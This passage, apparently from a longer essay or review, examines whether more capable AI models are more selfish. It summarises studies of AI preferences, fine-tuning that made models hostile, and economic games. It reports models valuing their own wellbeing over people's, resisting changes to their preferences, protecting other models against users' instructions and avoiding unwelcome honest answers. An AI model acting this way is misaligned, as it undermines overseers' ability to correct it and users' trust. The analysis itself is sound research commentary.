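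Another result from the three-constitution study supports the idea that models already have some of these characters available. Del Pinal and colleagues replaced the ten articles of the virtuous constitution with a single sentence, such as "Be virtuous" or an instruction to do what a wise person would do. With this training, Qwen authorised 8.7% of the harmful plans, almost the same as with the full constitution. It acted against decisions about itself less often, at 43.7% compared with 51.2%. The sentence did not define virtue, so the model must have relied on a concept of virtue it had already learned.

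These experiments modestly support the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis. A model gains most of its abilities from a long period of training on text, and a comparatively small set of examples can then make it more obedient, independent or hostile. Developers could presumably do the same to a more capable model, on purpose or by accident.

But developers cannot easily choose each trait separately. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write bad code, and it also started to recommend enslaving people. Someone who rewarded an AI for protecting itself might likewise get an AI that lied or resented its users, if those traits go together in the characters it learned from. This is another reason, besides Heylighen's account, to doubt the likelihood reading for language models.

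Pretraining on human writing may also make some bad goals easier to produce than others. Human writing is full of selfish and cruel characters but has few detailed portrayals of agents that care only about paperclips. A little fine-tuning might therefore be enough to bring out an egoist or a villain, while a paperclip maximiser might need extended reinforcement learning. Such training could weaken the influence of human characters, because it can reward behaviour that no character in a book would choose, such as moving in circles forever to collect points.

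## Whether more capable agents are more or less selfish

A small set of training examples can make a language model more hostile or more independent, but we can't infer from this whether selfishness becomes more or less common as AI systems become more capable. According to the likelihood reading of the orthogonality thesis, we can learn little about whether an AI is selfish from how intelligent it is. To test this, researchers need a measure of selfishness that works for both weak and strong systems. They have asked models to choose between outcomes, compared those choices with what the models do, and had models play games in which one player can gain at the others' expense.

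### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and some AI systems gaining citizenship in Japan. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. They used the answers to estimate how likely a model was to choose each outcome over the other.

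They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Because a model's answers vary, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. Suppose x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a spread of 0.5. The number inside Φ is about 1.41, so the model should choose x about 92% of the time. If one set of averages and spreads predicts nearly all of a model's choices, including some that the researchers left out when fitting it, the model's preferences are close to coherent.

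Larger models fitted this description better and had fewer cyclic preferences. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

More capable models therefore seem to be more coherent, at least in their stated preferences. But selfish and unselfish agents can be equally coherent, so to tell how selfish the models are, we have to look at which outcomes they rank highly.

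### What GPT-4o's wellbeing is worth to GPT-4o

Mazeika and colleagues compared how much a model values different things by calculating exchange rates. For each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, they asked about various quantities N and fitted the curve

U(N units of X) = a·ln N + b.

Because utility grows with the logarithm of quantity, going from one unit to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. The exchange rate between two goods is based on the quantities that have equal utility. If both goods have the same slope *a*, one unit of X is worth exp((b_X − b_Y)/a) units of Y, where *b* is each good's intercept. For example, if *a* is 1 and b_X exceeds b_Y by 2.3, one X is worth about ten Ys.

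Using this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also compared how much it valued the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems, measured in quality-adjusted life years, health economists' unit for time lived in good health. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which they call a degree of selfishness. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

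Even taken at face value, GPT-4o's finite exchange rate fits the self-favouring agent rather than the egoist. No number of healthy years for a stranger would compensate an egoist for losing one of its own, so there would be no exchange rate to calculate. An egoist would also have no reason to care about other AI systems for their own sake.

It is also unclear what a year of good health would be for a language model, or whether "GPT-4o" means the weights, a running instance or the trained character. The model may have only been comparing the terms "GPT-4o" and "middle-class American", without recognising that it was GPT-4o.

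The formula can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose two goods differ by 0.5 in *b*. If the slope is 0.5, one unit of the first is worth about 2.7 units of the second, but if the slope is 0.1, it is worth about 148. A low slope means that the model's answers depend little on quantity. If those answers slightly favour one group and barely change between ten lives and a thousand, the formula will therefore make the model seem willing to sacrifice an enormous number of people. A close fit doesn't rule this out, because a nearly flat curve can closely fit answers that barely vary with quantity.

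The result about GPT-4o's wellbeing concerns one model from 2024, so it can't show whether selfishness rises with capability. In the study's comparisons of models of different sizes, larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, though a few capable models were exceptions. Attraction to other kinds of power did not change with size. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. An agent that wanted only to help people would also try to keep its goal, so this opposition need not be selfish.

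### Are these really preferences?

A model that must answer "A" or "B" gives an answer even when it has no preference. When the options were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models were expressing indifference, much as a person with no preference might always pick the first option. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict the remaining choices better.

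This is a reasonable defence of the averaging. But a model that failed to understand a comparison, or ignored it, would also produce an even split, so an even split is not enough to show that the model is indifferent. The clearer preferences are harder to dismiss because, in GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, they stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the labels or added typing errors.

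Coherence also requires more than an absence of cycles. A model can have very few cycles and still change its choices when offered an extra option it would never choose. If someone is twice as likely to take the train as the bus, offering a second bus that is worse in every way should not change those odds. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that adding such an inferior option routinely changed the odds between the original two.

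It is also unclear whose preferences these are. A model can imitate many characters, and Mazeika and colleagues used one to simulate the preferences of American politicians. When a model answers without instructions to play anyone, it may be answering as the assistant its developers trained, or as the kind of AI its training text led it to predict. Its choices might then change with the character. The model also has no opportunity to reason about a choice when it has to answer with one letter.

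### When preferred outcomes make no difference

If a model's choices express its goals, it should presumably work harder for the outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about policies and about saving animals or people from different countries and religions. These utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for testing.

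Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. For each task, they compared a version written for an outcome the model ranked highly with one written for an outcome it ranked low. Excluding ties, a panel of three AI judges, who did not know which was which, preferred the version for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

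The models could have done better work. When the prompt stressed how much the competition mattered and asked for a strong performance, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. Promising a harmful outcome led to worse work, and the judges preferred the resulting work over a version that mentioned no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

An egoist might also produce the main result, because it would not work harder to save people it didn't care about. But an egoist should not have minded the harmful causes either, unless training had given it a habit of resisting them. A simpler explanation is that the models rank outcomes when asked to, without having those outcomes as goals. Zhou and Ackerman did not offer the models anything for themselves, such as protection from being replaced, so the experiment does not show whether such an offer would motivate them.

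### Models that must do the work they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices with immediate consequences. Each model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long, then had to begin the version it chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models were more likely to choose the short version when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

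The models also chose between questions to answer. Some were "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues devised to elicit writing similar to what the models had produced when allowed to write about whatever they liked. Nearly every model preferred these to every type of question that people had asked. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles.

The models avoided dull work and preferred amusing work, which might seem a little selfish in an employee, but their other preferences do not fit an agent concerned only with its own enjoyment. Their scores imply that, other things being equal, they would choose a question with a lot of room to be helpful over the comparison type about 76% of the time. They also preferred questions from people who seemed distressed. But they strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and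 would choose one only about 14% of the time. Avoiding them may protect people's feelings, but it also leaves people without answers they need.

Even a strong dislike of tedious work need not be self-regarding. A model may avoid sorting words because doing so is somehow bad for it, or because it has learned that long, repetitive lists make poor answers. The experiment did not test for selfishness, which would require setting the model's preference against someone else's interests, for instance by making it choose between a pleasant task and a dull one that a user urgently needed.

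In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025), Anthropic's models explored four virtual rooms containing letters. One room had letters about topics the model had said it liked, and the others had programming problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. Some trials added costs and rewards to the rooms. Where the models went generally matched what they said they liked, more closely for some models than for others. Stated preferences can therefore predict behaviour in some settings, even though they did not improve the writing in Zhou and Ackerman's competition.

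### Whose bad experience counts?

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested for something like self-concern by changing models' internal activity. They asked a model to write short passages about its experience in two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They had already identified a pattern of activity that distinguishes descriptions of pleasant states from those of unpleasant ones. While the model processed one of the zones, they added this pattern or its opposite. They then removed what they had added and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

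In five of the seven main models, the intervention reliably influenced the choice of zone even when the visible text was identical and only the stored results of earlier processing differed. The models tended to choose zones the researchers had associated with the pleasant pattern and avoid those associated with the unpleasant one.

The choice alone is poor evidence that the models cared about their own good and bad states. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and it also influenced the models' predictions about where somebody who had visited neither zone would go. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models represented the state as a property of the zone, not as a record of how they themselves had felt. This doesn't rule out self-concern, because an egoist might also avoid a place where someone else had suffered, as it could suffer there too.

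Berg and Kaiser also gave one model tools for controlling the intervention. The model did not tend to turn on the pleasant pattern, although we would expect an AI to do so if it valued only its own reward and could raise it directly. It regularly removed the unpleasant pattern, and more often when the pattern was stronger.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that recent models also act to protect other models, sometimes against their users' instructions. This behaviour does not fit an agent that values only itself.

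### Reasoning in a public goods game

Games let researchers compare an agent's own gain more directly with other people's. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game in which four players start with 100 points each and choose whether to contribute all or none of them to a group project. The project doubles every contribution and divides the total equally, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 of them. If everybody contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, but a player who contributes nothing while the others contribute ends up with 250.

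GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33% of trials. In one trial with five steps, the model's last step was to consider the uncertainty and ensure its self-interest. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again also reduced cooperation, by about 58%.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models. In each pair, one version answered directly and the other was built to reason at length or had extended reasoning turned on. The games included a one-off prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

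| Model | Points given in dictator game | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100% | 99% |
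| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1 | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but by widely varying amounts. Most pairs consist of two separately trained models, so something other than reasoning could explain part of the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o allow cleaner comparisons, because each was tested with and without reasoning. Cooperation fell slightly when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used extended thinking and by about two-thirds when GPT-4o wrote out its steps, so reasoning can make a model much less cooperative but doesn't always do so.

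Li and Shirado also had groups of four play for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o cooperated almost all the time, while groups of o1 cooperated only about 20% of the time. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and sharing in what GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then cooperated less over the rounds, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. If every player would stop contributing once anyone defected, a selfish player should contribute whenever it thinks the chance of another round is at least one in three.

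### Rewards, punishments and free riders

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game in which players could also reward and punish each other. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally within the group. In the group with sanctions, players could spend further tokens on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

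Each player would receive 52 tokens per round if everybody contributed fully, and 40 if nobody contributed anything. The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment. Free riders are players who contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Nearly none by the end | Not reported |
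| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the others, which agrees with Li and Shirado's results. But across the three versions of o3-mini, the average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run, so neither is very reliable.

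More reasoning did not make the players better at gaining tokens either. If the o3-mini players with high reasoning were egoists, they served their own interests poorly. They earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned by contributing nothing and leaving each other alone. Contributions increase a group's total and rewards only move tokens between players, so the shortfall must have come from players punishing each other.

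Models that cooperated successfully relied on rewards and rarely punished, whereas the human players punished more often than they rewarded. Rewarding and punishing both cost a player tokens, and others share the benefit of better behaviour, so an egoist would do either only if it expected to gain more from future contributions than it spent.

### Selfish players or students of game theory?

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, the textbook answer for a player who wants as many points as possible is to defect. The prompts presented the situation as a game and listed the points the model would earn, so a reasoning model might treat earning points as its task and work out the answer as it would in an exam. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models whose cooperation collapsed were more likely than cooperative ones to justify their decisions with game theory. One copy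 of o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

The points were no use to the models outside the game, so keeping them may have served only the goal of playing well, just as a person who bankrupts her friends at Monopoly is not necessarily greedy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold the game as a story for two models, and the pattern largely remained. This suggests that the models weren't responding just to familiar wording, although they might have recognised the same problem in a new setting.

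The dictator game is a problem for both explanations, because a selfish player and a textbook player trying to maximise its points would both give nothing. The reasoning models still gave away between 28 and 42 points on average, and o1 gave nothing in only 16% of trials. Many also gave up points to punish unfairness. In another of Li and Shirado's games, o1 could give up six points to penalise a player who had taken points from somebody else, and it did so 59% of the time.

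Fixed weights on an agent's own points and its partner's points do not explain this pattern. Suppose an agent values each of its own points at *a* and each of its partner's at *b*. In the dictator game, giving a point away loses the agent *a* in value and gains it *b*, so it gives only if *b* is at least as large as *a*. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner receives twice what the agent gives up, so cooperating is worthwhile if *b* is more than half of *a*. An agent that gives in the dictator game should therefore also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but o1 usually gave in the first game and defected in the second.

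A concern for fairness together with distrust would explain o1's choices better. An agent that dislikes unequal results will share its points with a partner who has none. But if it expects its partner to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, it will defect too, because cooperating would leave it with nothing and the partner with 300 points, while defecting would leave both with 100. Other explanations are possible, but this one shows that a failure to cooperate need not come from selfishness. Researchers could test it by telling the model that its partner had already cooperated, since a fair-minded player would then cooperate and an egoist would still defect.

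All the models in these two studies date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to the much more capable models that have appeared since.

### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study of people by Rand, Greene and Nowak. Participants who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more, and Rand and his colleagues suggested that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. Researchers still dispute this interpretation. Even if it is right, the study compared quick and slow decisions, not more and less intelligent people.

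*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) examined whether general mental ability is linked to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. It found no consistent support for the idea of the "evil genius", or for the opposite idea that people turn to manipulation to make up for lower intelligence. The later, larger analysis of 143 studies agrees with this result.

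Intelligence seems to affect how people behave when they interact repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) grouped participants by intelligence test score and had them play repeated games. The higher-scoring groups came to cooperate much more. The effect was strong in games where defecting brings a gain now but a larger loss later, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

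Someone who cares only about winning money should also cooperate in a repeated game like this, and the more intelligent players may have been better at working this out. Their cooperation therefore does not show that they are less selfish. Greater intelligence could make the same egoist more cooperative in a long relationship and less cooperative with a stranger they will never meet again. Researchers who measured only cooperation could mistake these changes in behaviour for changes in people's goals.

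### From a correlation to possible minds

A correlation between capability and selfishness in people or current models can't refute the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis, since somebody might still be able to build an AI that doesn't fit the correlation. It could count against the likelihood reading, but only for agents that come about in roughly the same way as those in the sample.

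Language models share much of their training text and are developed by similar methods, just as people share an evolutionary history and usually grow up depending on others. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of larger models were more alike, which they suspect is partly due to overlapping training data. Wang and colleagues also found that models from ten providers had similar preferences about which types of question to answer. This is some evidence against the likelihood reading for language models, because knowing that such a model is highly capable helps us to predict what it will say it prefers. But the similarity also means that testing twenty models is much less informative than testing twenty independently developed minds.

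Developers' choices could also make stronger models less selfish on average, even if capability had no effect on selfishness. Suppose that 5% of models with thorough safety training are selfish, compared with 50% of other models, however capable they are. If developers give this training to 20% of their weak models and 90% of their strong ones, then 41% of the weak models will be selfish but only 9.5% of the strong ones. Someone who knew only that a model was strong could correctly infer that it was probably unselfish. But if a developer skipped the training for an even stronger model, it would have a 50% chance of being selfish.

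To find out whether capability itself makes agents more or less selfish, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the training the same. Turning extended thinking on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close, but it changes only how long the model reasons before answering, not how much it knows or how well it can plan.
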